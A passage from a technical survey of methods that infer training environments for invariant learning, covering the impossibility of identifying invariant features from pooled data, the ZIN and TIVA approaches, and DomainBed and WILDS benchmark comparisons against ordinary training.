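| Decorr | 40% and 5% | 34.9% |
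| Original environments | 20% and 10% | 30.2% |

EIIL's environments differed more than the original ones, yet its error was far higher. EIIL tends to fail when shape is the better cue, as it is in this version. Decorr's environments differed most in colour but still did worse than the original ones.

EDNIL came closest to an ideal partition. With 20% of labels flipped, its environments almost separated the images by whether colour matched the label, and its test accuracy was 75.2%, the same as IRM's with exactly that partition. On harder data, EDNIL did better than ERM but worse than IRM with an ideal partition. For waterbirds on land, EDNIL scored 78.6%, ERM 72.8% and IRM 83.2%. On sentence pairs whose wording gives a misleading clue to the label, EDNIL scored 54.5%, ERM 52.6% and IRM 56.9%.

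### Number of environments, cost and stability

| Method | Number of environments | Cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Chosen automatically | Two networks and a clustering step | Too many clusters give unstable estimates of worst-group accuracy |
| Decorr | Chosen by the user, usually 2 or 3 | One weight per example | Error varied by 6.2 points on Colored MNIST |
| HRM | Chosen by the user | Repeated clustering and training | No guarantee that clustering converges |
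| KerHRM | Chosen by the user | High for large networks or datasets | Accuracy varied by 11.5 points on Colored MNIST |
| EDNIL | Tuned between 2 and 5 | 2 minutes on Colored MNIST, 40 on Waterbirds | Accuracy varied by 0.4 and 4.3 points |
| UAED | A distribution, sampled 3 to 5 times per batch | Several transformed versions of each batch | Accuracy varied by 1.6 points on Colored MNIST |
| DynaInfer | Chosen by the user | Every environment's network predicts every trajectory | Can stop at a poor partition |

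The variations are, or appear to be, standard deviations over repeated runs. The results come from different papers and versions of Colored MNIST, but Huang and colleagues compared EDNIL and KerHRM on the same task. Even in that comparison, KerHRM used only 5,000 images because of the computation it requires, while EDNIL used 50,000.

Several methods tolerate being given too many environments. EDNIL's extra heads become redundant, and KerHRM's accuracy on simulated data stayed between 66.8% and 69.8% with two to five clusters, although clustering slows down when the number is far from the true one. DynaInfer usually works best with the true number and remains stable above it, so a user can increase the number until accuracy stops improving. In *Coping with Change* (2023), Decorr's accuracy at telling similar categories apart fell slightly, from 90.84% with two environments to 90.20% with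 six, perhaps because each environment had too few images.

Some of these methods also work when the data have only one recorded environment, where IRM has nothing to compare. Liao and colleagues trained models on one year of company data to predict whether share prices would rise. Decorr's average error was 43.96%, against 46.79% for ERM. But a single year can still contain companies in very different conditions, so this result doesn't show what happens when the data really come from one source.

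If the pooled data come from a single environment, HRM could treat noise as a difference between environments. When its assumed noise is smaller than the real noise, two parallel regressions, one for high labels and one for low, fit better than one. A genuine cause would then look unstable across the inferred environments. EDNIL would divide Colored MNIST in the same way whether the images came from environments with 10% and 20% of colours swapped or from one with 15%, because the pooled data have the same distribution. The partition is useful in both cases because both include images that break the colour rule. UAED creates its own environments, so it needs only one source. DynaInfer tolerates extra environments, which suggests that it might also work with one, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on data with three or more true environments.

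## Whether invariant features can be identified without environment labels

Different sets of environments can produce identical pooled data, even though the invariant feature may differ between them. In *ZIN*, Lin, Zhu, Tan and Cui use this to prove that no algorithm can identify the invariant features from pooled inputs and labels alone. Identifying them also requires a further assumption or extra information.

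### Two processes with the same pooled data

Their example has a binary label and two binary features. One feature can stand for the label suggested by a digit's shape and the other for the label suggested by its colour, as in Colored MNIST.

In the first process, shape is a fair coin flip and causes the label, which equals it 75% of the time. Colour then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second process, colour is a fair coin flip and causes the label, which equals it 85% of the time. Shape then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

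Given the label, the two features make their errors independently, so each probability below is a product. For instance, 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

| Features that match the label | Shape is the cause: environments 1 and 2 | Colour is the cause: environments 1 and 2 | Equal mixture, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 and 0.675 | 0.680 and 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 and 0.075 | 0.120 and 0.105 | 0.1125 |
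| Colour only | 0.200 and 0.225 | 0.170 and 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 and 0.025 | 0.030 and 0.045 | 0.0375 |

An algorithm that receives only the pooled data gets the same input in both cases, so it must treat them the same way. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in the test environment. Following shape is then right 75% of the time if shape is the cause and 10% if colour is. Following colour is right 10% of the time if shape is the cause and 85% if colour is. No rule based on these two features, even a randomized one, exceeds about 55% in both tests. With environment labels the problem is easy, because only the true cause matches the label equally often in both environments.

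### The general theorem

The theorem extends this to any pooled distribution with invariant and spurious features. There is always another process that generates exactly the same distribution but in which at least one of those spurious features is invariant.

The proof generates the variables in a different order. With X_c for the invariant features and X_s for the spurious ones, any joint distribution can be written as

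P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_c | Y, X_s)

The new process draws the spurious features X_s first, then the label given X_s, then the formerly invariant features given both. Each step uses only the earlier variables and a fresh random number, so the result is a valid causal model in which the label depends directly on X_s. If there are several invariant features, the proof makes only one of them non-invariant.

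The result holds even with unlimited data, so a larger dataset doesn't help. But the two processes need not be equally plausible, since anyone who knows what a digit is will expect its shape to matter more than its colour. The theorem also doesn't imply that environment inference fails on any particular dataset. An algorithm that always discards the stronger of two cues will succeed whenever the stronger cue is spurious.

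Environment labels do not always resolve the ambiguity either. Suppose shape matched the class label in every pooled image. Shape would then match it in every training environment too, so no division of the data could show that shape was spurious, even if colour were the cause.

### A dataset where colour is the cause

Lin and colleagues built the second process with real digit images and called the dataset MCOLOR. Colour determines the label, apart from 15% random flips, and the digit's shape is the spurious feature. They then ran the same methods on both datasets, with these test accuracies:

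| Method | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 47.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% | 47.7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 42.5% |
| IRM with the recorded environments | 66.4% | 84.7% | 75.6% |

Colour is the better cue in both pools, so EIIL's reference model relies on it in both, and the final model learns to avoid it. Avoiding colour is correct on Colored MNIST but fails badly on MCOLOR, where EIIL's training accuracy of 74.0% suggests that it relied almost entirely on shape. The averages are close to what the example predicts. Always following colour would average 47.5% over the two tests, and always following shape would average 42.5%.

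IRM's results show that MCOLOR is not unusually hard. Environment labels were enough for IRM to train the same kind of network to rely on shape in one dataset and colour in the other.

### Dividing the data by auxiliary information

Lin and colleagues' way out is to use auxiliary information, Z, recorded beside each input and label. It might be the time or place of a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function ρ that takes Z and returns the probability that an example belongs to each of K environments. The objective is

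R(w, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)]

Here Φ is the representation, w is the shared classifier, and Rₖ is the loss with each example weighted by its probability of belonging to environment k. The classifier wₖ is fitted to environment k alone, so each bracket measures how much the loss in that environment would fall if it had its own classifier. Training minimizes the objective over Φ and w and maximizes it over ρ and the separate classifiers. It therefore selects, from the partitions Z allows, the one where separate classifiers would most reduce the loss under the current representation.

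With flexible classifiers and unlimited data, the penalty equals the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the environment. If Z revealed the original Colored MNIST environments, a representation using both shape and colour would have a loss of 0.511 bits and a penalty of 0.0123 bits. Shape alone would have a loss of 0.811 bits and no penalty, so it would have the lower total once the penalty weight λ exceeded about 24.

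The simpler, practical version replaces the brackets with squared gradients. It learns ρ while training an ordinary model, then freezes ρ and trains with the invariance penalty. This is close to EIIL's procedure, except that the partition here can depend only on Z.

### The two conditions

The conditions that EDNIL adopts for its single inferred partition come from the theory of ZIN, where they apply to all the partitions that Z allows:

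1. H(Y | X_c, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_c) for every ρ
2. H(Y | S, ρ(Z)) < H(Y | S) for at least one ρ, for each spurious feature S

The first condition requires the invariant features to stay invariant however Z divides the data. It holds if Z carries no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. The second requires that, for each spurious feature, at least one division changes the feature's relation to the label by more than some fixed amount.

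Both conditions are necessary for this objective. If the first fails, the maximization can produce a partition that makes a true cause look unstable, and a large λ then leads the model to drop it. If the second fails for some spurious feature, adding that feature to the model lowers the error without increasing the penalty.

Lin and colleagues prove that, for a suitable range of λ, the two conditions are also sufficient when the method selects among given features. The proof assumes that the classifier is flexible, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding another feature never hides the instability of a spurious one. The last assumption fails when the invariant features predict the label perfectly, because they leave no uncertainty that knowing the environment could reduce. A version of the theorem covers linear mixtures of features, but none covers nonlinear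 representations such as those of a deep network.

A simulation tested the conditions directly. Each example had two map coordinates, and the spurious relation changed along only one of them:

| Information used to divide the data | First condition | Second condition | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Met | Met | 77.3% |
| The coordinate that matters | Met | Met | 77.2% |
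| The other coordinate | Met | Violated | 16.8% |
| The inputs | Violated | Met | 26.0% |
| The inputs and the label | Violated | Met | 58.9% |

ERM scored 16.6% in this setting, almost the same as ZIN given the irrelevant coordinate. EIIL scored 58.7%, almost the same as ZIN given the inputs and the label.

### What the conditions mean for EIIL

EIIL can assign each training example to either environment, so it can split the data by label. Under that split, even a true cause fails the first condition. Lin and colleagues conclude that EIIL is not guaranteed to find the invariant features.

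That conclusion is consistent with EIIL's success on Colored MNIST, because the first condition covers every partition that could arise, while EIIL trains on just one. When its reference model relies on colour, the resulting partition leaves shape invariant on Colored MNIST but makes the true cause look spurious on MCOLOR.

### Choosing the auxiliary information

A causal diagram helps to choose Z. If the time or place affects the scene in a photograph, and the scene's invariant features determine the label, then time and place satisfy the first condition. A variable that directly causes the label or results from it violates that condition. Lin and colleagues recommend using as much information as the condition allows, because more variables make it more likely that each spurious feature will vary under some division.

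The first condition is hard to check because it refers to the invariant features, which the method is meant to find. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a probe that compares how much information the environments carry about the labels with how much they carry about an ordinary model's predictions. The difference was within 0.003 of zero on three of four benchmarks, which the paper takes as a sign that the inputs account for the link between environment and label. But those inputs include the spurious features. In both two-bit processes, labels and predictions are equally balanced in each environment, so the probe would return zero for both processes and could not distinguish them.

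Recorded environments must also differ in ways that separate invariant variables from spurious ones. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives three conditions for this in regression. Dropping an invariant variable must break the invariance, adding a spurious one must make the relationship with the outcome differ between environments, and spurious variables must not exactly compensate for a missing invariant one.

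Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a number γ to measure how much environments differ. When γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. In one of their models, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. They also construct problems with two labelled environments in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant features from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm would have to solve another problem that they assume to be hard. So even when environment labels make the invariant features identifiable, finding them may take an impractical amount of computation.

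### Results on simulated and real data

In the main simulation, the relation between the spurious feature and the label changed halfway through a time period, and ZIN received the time as Z. The table gives accuracy in the worst of four test environments. The rows are ordered from the case where the invariant feature predicts the label better to the case where the spurious feature is better by the widest margin.

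| Invariant feature matches label | Spurious feature matches label, in each half | ERM | EIIL | HRM | ZIN | IRM with true halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% and 70% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 50.0% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 99.9% and 80% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 99.9% and 70% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 90% | 99.9% and 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
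| 80% | 99.9% and 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 80% | 99.9% and 90% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ERM gets steadily worse down the table, while EIIL gets steadily better, as expected of a method that treats the stronger cue as spurious. ZIN stays within a percentage point of IRM throughout. HRM remains at chance, apparently because it learned no useful model for this classification task.

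ZIN sometimes did better than IRM did when given the true environments. In a simulation with four blocks of territory, the blocks formed two pairs, and the relations were identical within each pair. ZIN merged the duplicates and reached 78.0% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 71.3% for IRM with all four blocks.

Results on real data were less uniform:

| Task and auxiliary information | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with given environments |
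|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (year built), worst test error | 0.670 | 1.391 | 0.482 | 0.682 |
| Smiling faces (seven annotations), worst accuracy | 47.6% | 50.5% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| Land cover (location), accuracy in Africa | 58.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% | – |

In the house price experiment, the models trained on houses built up to 1950 and predicted the prices of later ones. Each price was measured relative to other houses built in the same year, which removes the year's most direct influence on the label. ZIN, which learned how to divide the years into environments, did better than IRM, which used five ten-year periods. Giving EIIL the year as well raised its worst error slightly, to 1.420, so the year is useful only if the method partitions the data by year alone.

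The faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, sampled so that smiling was correlated with gender. ZIN did not receive the gender annotation. With one other annotation, its worst accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. This rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. The results fit the advice to use more variables, although the particular variables added may matter more than their number. One of the seven, high cheekbones, is a doubtful choice because smiling raises the cheeks, and a variable that results from the label violates the first condition.

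The land cover task was to classify satellite measurements as grassland or one of five other types, with training data from outside Africa. When ZIN used climate instead of location, its accuracy in Africa fell from 66.1% to 62.5%. Climate helps determine what grows in a place, so it gives information about the label. EIIL needed no auxiliary information and came within 1.3 percentage points of the best version of ZIN. Lin and colleagues suggest that EIIL's reference model happened to learn the spurious features.

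### Finding the auxiliary variable among the inputs

ZIN still needs a person with enough causal knowledge to choose Z. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to remove that step with a method called TIVA. It searches the inputs for features that are independent of the label and uses them to divide the data.

Tan and colleagues assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, never because two influences happen to cancel. Under this assumption, a variable that is independent of the label can't be one of its effects. Any variable that isn't an effect of the label is independent of it given the label's direct causes, which is what ZIN's first condition requires. An algorithm can also test independence from the label, at least approximately.

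For tabular data, TIVA trains a predictor that uses as few columns as possible, then selects the columns the predictor didn't use. For images, it trains an encoder whose output helps reconstruct the image but doesn't help a second network predict the label.

TIVA is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it assumes that suitable features exist and that they reveal how each spurious relation varies. Neither feature in the two-bit example qualifies, since both predict the label. Learned features are riskier than given ones because learning could combine the two into a feature that records whether shape and colour agree. This feature is independent of the label, so it passes TIVA's test. But shape matches the label 94% of the time when shape and colour agree and 35% when they don't, so dividing the data by agreement would make shape look unstable even if it were a true cause.

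The theorem for TIVA also has a gap. Like Decorr, TIVA divides the data by inputs that the final predictor can also use, so the most accurate predictor on all the inputs incurs no penalty. Tan and colleagues adopt the assumption that adding a feature never hides a spurious one, but this assumption is false for the features that define the partition. The theorem would need an added condition that the final predictor cannot use those features.

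The experiments are more favourable than the theory. On land cover in Africa, both versions of TIVA reached 68.3%, two points above ZIN. On house prices, TIVA's worst error was 0.427 with learned features and 0.429 with selected ones, against 0.482 for ZIN. On the faces, learned features gave a worst accuracy of 60.3%, between ERM and ZIN, and selected features gave 45.7%, below ERM. In the last setting of the time simulation, both versions scored about 35%, against 64.7% for ZIN. Choosing Z automatically can thus work better than having a person choose it, but it is less dependable.

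### The same ambiguity in graphs and recommendations

A molecule can be represented as a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are bonds. A classifier should rely on the part of the graph that determines the property of interest and ignore parts, such as a common scaffold, that merely accompany it in the training data. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove that these parts can't be told apart from pooled graphs alone. They consider graphs with two pieces. Suppose one piece matches the label 80% of the time in each of two equally sized environments, while the other matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Each piece then matches the label 80% of the time in the pooled data, and exchanging their roles leaves the pooled distribution unchanged.

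Generating new environments can make invariant features harder to identify. Some methods split graphs into an estimated invariant part and an estimated spurious part, then recombine parts from different graphs. Suppose the invariant part matches the label 75% of the time and the spurious part 85%, and the method mistakes each for the other. In the new graphs, the spurious part still matches the label 85% of the time, but the invariant part matches it only 50% of the time, no better than chance.

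Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that should make the problem solvable. Each spurious feature's relation to the label must vary between training environments, and the same kind of feature, spurious or invariant, must be more strongly related to the label in every environment. They state that the second assumption resolves the counterexample from ZIN, but it doesn't. Colour is the stronger feature in all four environments of that example, so both processes satisfy both assumptions and still have the same pooled distribution.

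Their method, GALA, trains an ordinary model, separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and looks for the subgraph that is most alike across the two sets among graphs with the same label. On artificial graphs with three classes, accuracy was:

| Match with the label: invariant piece, spurious piece | ERM | GALA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| 0.8, 0.7 | 75.7% | 83.7% |
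| 0.8, 0.9 | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 42.7% | 72.5% |

GALA did well whichever piece was stronger, which no method could do on the bare two-bit problem. This is probably because the pieces of these graphs also differ in structure, so a network can treat them differently. GALA also ranked first on all eight of the more realistic datasets, but its lead over ERM on the six drug datasets was only 0.8 to 3.8 points. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025) argues that the subgraph GALA finds may still not be the true invariant one.

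*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) replaces environment labels with the assumption that the causal part of a graph varies less between environments than the rest of the graph. The method estimates this variation from the size of the network's internal features, which tends to shrink on unfamiliar inputs. The assumption is reasonable for molecules if a small set of chemical groups determines the property being predicted. It would not help with the two-bit example, where each feature is 1 exactly half the time in every environment.

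Recommender systems have a similar problem. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, prove that records of users' choices do not determine which preferences are stable and which depend on circumstances. Their method, like ZIN, adds observed context about each user. It also restricts the mathematical form of how circumstances can affect preferences, and its guarantee holds only if that form is correct. The method ranked first on all twelve measures of performance under changed conditions.

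### Invariance without class labels

The unsupervised version of IRM in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) uses environment labels but no class labels, so it does not get around the theorem. Norman and Meir look for features whose own distribution is the same in every environment.

The linear method resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The method first finds the directions that the difference between two environments' covariance matrices maps to zero, then picks the one with the most variance. In the demonstration, three measurements combine a stable factor, with weights (1, 1, 1), and a factor whose variance is 10 in one environment and 2 in the other, with weights (1, 1, −1). The method adds the measurements in the proportions 1, 1 and 2, which cancels the second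 factor completely and keeps part of the first.

A second method uses neural networks, with one encoder shared by all environments and a separate one for each environment. It was trained on images of digits with a white square, which was in a different corner in each environment. It could then generate images that kept the digit but moved the square to match the environment.

Without class labels, however, neither method has a basis for discarding colour in Colored MNIST. Half the images are red in both training environments, so colour is an invariant feature in this sense and is spurious only in relation to the label.

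### Whether built-in biases are good enough

One reply to the theorem is that real data and networks are not arbitrary. If the features that networks learn first are usually misleading, a method that treats them as spurious will usually be right. EIIL's result on land cover supports this view, as does XRM's performance on Waterbirds, which was close to that achieved with human labels. Lin and colleagues themselves attribute the success of earlier inference methods to such biases, and ask only that researchers state them.

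But a bias cannot distinguish Colored MNIST from MCOLOR, because the pooled images have the same distribution. It can only determine which of the two datasets the method gets right. How often inference works therefore depends on how often the dominant feature is spurious in practice, which these experiments don't measure. Benchmarks probably overstate this frequency, since researchers built Colored MNIST and Waterbirds to make ERM fail. On house prices, where nobody planted a spurious feature, EIIL's worst error was twice that of ERM.

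Identifying the right feature can take very little additional information. In the two-bit example, someone who could label one image from the test environment, chosen so that shape and colour disagree, would pick the right feature at least 96% of the time.

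## How these methods compare with ordinary training on benchmarks

Environment labels can reveal which feature to trust in small constructed problems. To test whether the methods that use them do better on real photographs, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a public software suite that runs each method on the same image datasets, with the same networks and amount of tuning. They found that well-tuned ERM did about as well as any of eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM and group DRO.

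### The DomainBed experiment

DomainBed contains seven datasets that record which environment each example came from. In PACS, for example, the environments are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each environment in a dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models on the other environments and measured accuracy on the one left out.

The researchers tested each method with 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. They ran the whole study three times, because a single search might favour a method by luck. They trained 45,900 networks in total. Some earlier papers had not explained how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data to choose them.

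The table gives average accuracy over the hidden environments. "Familiar" means the researchers chose the settings using validation images from the training environments, and "hidden" means they used validation images from the test environment.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM, familiar | IRM, familiar | ERM, hidden | IRM, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour matches the label | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |
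| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| PACS | Style of picture | 85.7% | 84.4% | 87.1% | 84.6% |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5% | 66.6% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap location | 47.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% | 50.9% |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 36.0% |
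| Average | | 67.0% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM averages 70.7%.

Their version of ERM also beat the best published result on all four datasets where they made the comparison, for instance by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images). The result means that many earlier papers had compared their methods with a weak baseline. It does not refute those papers, because other methods might gain from the same techniques.

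### Choosing the final model

Someone who has trained 20 networks must choose one without knowing how each will perform in a new environment. The usual approach is to set aside some images from the training environments and pick the network that does best on them, which assumes that the new environment resembles the old ones. Another approach is to leave out each training environment in turn and pick the settings that work best on the omitted environments. This assumes that the old and new environments are drawn from the same distribution over environments.

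DomainBed also reports results for settings chosen using labelled images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it indicates what a method could achieve with better settings. They evaluated only 20 choices of settings on the test environment, once each, and did not use the test images to decide when to stop training.

Colored MNIST shows how much the choice of validation data matters. When the environment with reversed colours is hidden, predicting from colour is right on 85% of validation images from the training environments, and predicting from shape is right on 75%. Validating on these images therefore favours a network that relies on colour, even if IRM has produced a better one. Validating on a left-out training environment doesn't help either, because colour also predicts the label there. Each network also then trains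 on a single environment, and IRM needs at least two to compare. With this approach IRM scored 36.3% and ERM 34.2%.

The averages near 52% include a complete failure on the reversed environment. When that environment is among the training data, colour matches the label in at most half of the pooled images, so ERM should learn shape and score about 75%. When it is hidden, ERM should follow colour and score about 10%. The average over the three choices of hidden environment would be 53%, close to what all nine methods scored when the validation data came from the training environments.

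Using test images to choose a network raised IRM's score by 18.4 points and ERM's by 6.5. Picking one network out of 20 conveys at most 4.3 bits about the test environment, but one bit is enough to choose between colour and shape. The penalty still helped, because none of the 20 ERM runs produced an equally good network.

Scores in newer work also depend on how the model is chosen. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train networks so that the gradients from different environments point in similar directions. One version of their method scored 64.7% on Colored MNIST when they chose the model using test images and 51.4% when they used images from the training environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating a method as incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

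This also affects methods presented as needing no environment labels. Just Train Twice, for instance, infers which training examples to repeat, but it selects its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires a group label for every validation example. In Waterbirds, these labels also reveal that the background is the spurious feature. A method tuned this way needs fewer labels than group DRO, but it still uses information that the pooled data lack. XRM can choose its settings without such labels.

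Worst-group accuracy is also a noisy guide when the smallest group is small. Suppose that group has 50 validation images, and 20 networks are each right on 80% of such images, with independent errors. The best of the 20 validation scores will typically be about 90% by luck.

### Better training and larger pretrained models

A method's backbone is the network it starts from, usually one already trained on a large collection of images. DomainBed used ResNet-50, a convolutional network. *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) report newer figures for ResNet-50 and for two small transformers, ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S/16.

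In the table, the 2020 figures come from DomainBed with familiar validation data, the 2025 figures from Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from Nguyen and colleagues. MESSI is Nguyen and colleagues' own method. The averages cover the four datasets shown.

| Year | Method | Backbone | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ERM | ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 60.4% |
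| 2020 | IRM | ResNet-50 | 84.4% | 66.6% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 58.7% |
| 2025 | ERM | ResNet-50 | 87.7% | 70.5% | 52.6% | 48.5% | 64.8% |
| 2025 | Average of 18 networks' weights | ResNet-50 | 89.2% | 71.7% | 55.7% | 48.4% | 66.3% |
| 2025 | High-rate Mixout | ResNet-50 | 87.9% | 72.1% | 58.4% | 47.7% | 66.5% |
| 2025 | ERM | ViT-S/16 | 86.0% | 71.1% | 42.3% | 47.5% | 61.7% |
| 2026 | ERM | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
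| 2026 | IRM | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| 2026 | ERM | DeiT-S/16 | 86.2% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| 2026 | MESSI | DeiT-S/16 | 90.9% | 76.1% | 49.3% | 48.6% | 66.2% |

IRM is 7.6 points behind ERM in the 2026 figures but less than two points behind in the 2020 ones. On Office-Home, IRM's accuracy is 8.4 points lower in the 2026 figures than in the 2020 ones with the same backbone, so the training setup or the tuning must account for much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues call their ResNet-50 baselines "reported", so they may have taken them from other papers. The 2020 comparison is better evidence of how far IRM falls behind because it used equal tuning.

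ERM's results depend heavily on the training recipe. The 2025 version averages 4.4 points more than the 2020 version with the same backbone, a larger gain than any method in DomainBed achieved over ERM. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tested CORAL, which they call the strongest method for learning invariant features. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments. It averaged 67.3% over five datasets, compared with 67.8% for ERM.

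Weight averaging helped more. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues averaged the weights of the 18 networks from their search over settings to make a single network. This added 1.5 points to ERM's average on the four datasets above. It requires 18 times as much training, but the final network is no slower to use.

High-rate Mixout gets a similar gain from one training run. At each step it temporarily resets a random 80% of the convolutional filters to their pretrained values, which keeps the final network close to its starting point. Most of the gain came from Terra Incognita, a dataset of camera-trap images, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning may have damaged features that would have been useful at new locations.

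In Nguyen and colleagues' results, replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with the newer DeiT-S/16 raised ERM's accuracy by more than five points on Office-Home and DomainNet but lowered it by 5.2 points on Terra Incognita.

Pretraining on web data raises a further doubt, because the hidden environment may not be new to the model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, does well on the standard benchmarks without any training on them, and that the environments within each benchmark were not clearly separated. The paper suggests, but does not establish, that the pretraining data may include the benchmark images or similar ones. For its own test, it fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then evaluates it on datasets with larger visual differences and other classes.

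### Natural shifts in WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned how realistic the datasets were. For example, hiding all cartoons from training is somewhat artificial, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect and label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice, with data that include medical images, satellite images and text. In its camera-trap dataset, iWildCam, the task is to recognize 182 species, and the training images come from 243 camera locations. One test set uses images from the training cameras, and another uses images from new cameras. The usual measure is macro F1, which weights every species equally, so a model can't score well just by recognizing the many empty pictures.

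iWildCam also has a validation set from cameras that are absent from the training data. A researcher can therefore choose a model by how well it copes with new locations without looking at the test images. This requires labels from additional locations, which a small project may not have.

Results on a benchmark of realistic data did not overturn those from DomainBed. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues cite both benchmarks as evidence that the conventional methods have not consistently beaten ERM under fair model selection.

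### What the benchmarks measure

These results are evidence against invariance only if the benchmarks contain the problem that invariance is meant to solve. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds of shift, following an earlier benchmark called OoDBench+. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation in the training data changes or reverses in the test data.

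A model trained on photographs and tested on sketches faces mainly a diversity shift. IRM is designed to find features whose relation to the label is stable, which may not help the model recognize a dog from its outline in a sketch. Apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets mostly test diversity shift.

*Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar objection to the satellite images in WILDS. Label frequencies differ between Africa and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer, and the spurious correlations do not reverse. Waterbirds and the CelebA faces contain strong spurious correlations, but their test images do not come from a new environment. Colored MNIST has both strong spurious correlations and a new test environment, but coloured digits are much simpler than natural backgrounds.

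Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noticed that techniques for raising accuracy on data from the training environments also raised it in the held-out environments. Where this happens, improving ERM is a sensible strategy. In 2025, Salaudeen and others argued that a model cannot score higher on benchmarks with this pattern by ignoring spurious features.

Colored MNIST illustrates the argument. Suppose a classifier follows colour on some randomly chosen images and shape on the rest. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, and colour does so 85% of the time in the pooled training data. The table compares two possible test environments.

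| Images on which it follows colour | Training accuracy | Test accuracy if colour is right 80% of the time | Test accuracy if colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 10% |

In the first test environment, colour has become less reliable but is still a better guide than shape, so the classifier that uses colour most scores highest. Ignoring colour helps only if colour's accuracy in the test environment falls below 75%. Models that exploit a spurious feature can therefore score higher on a benchmark than models that ignore it.

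A positive relation between existing models' accuracy in training and test environments doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of harmful shortcuts. If all the tested models rely on a spurious feature to the same extent, the ones that are better at recognizing shape will be more accurate in both, even though every model would gain from ignoring the spurious feature.

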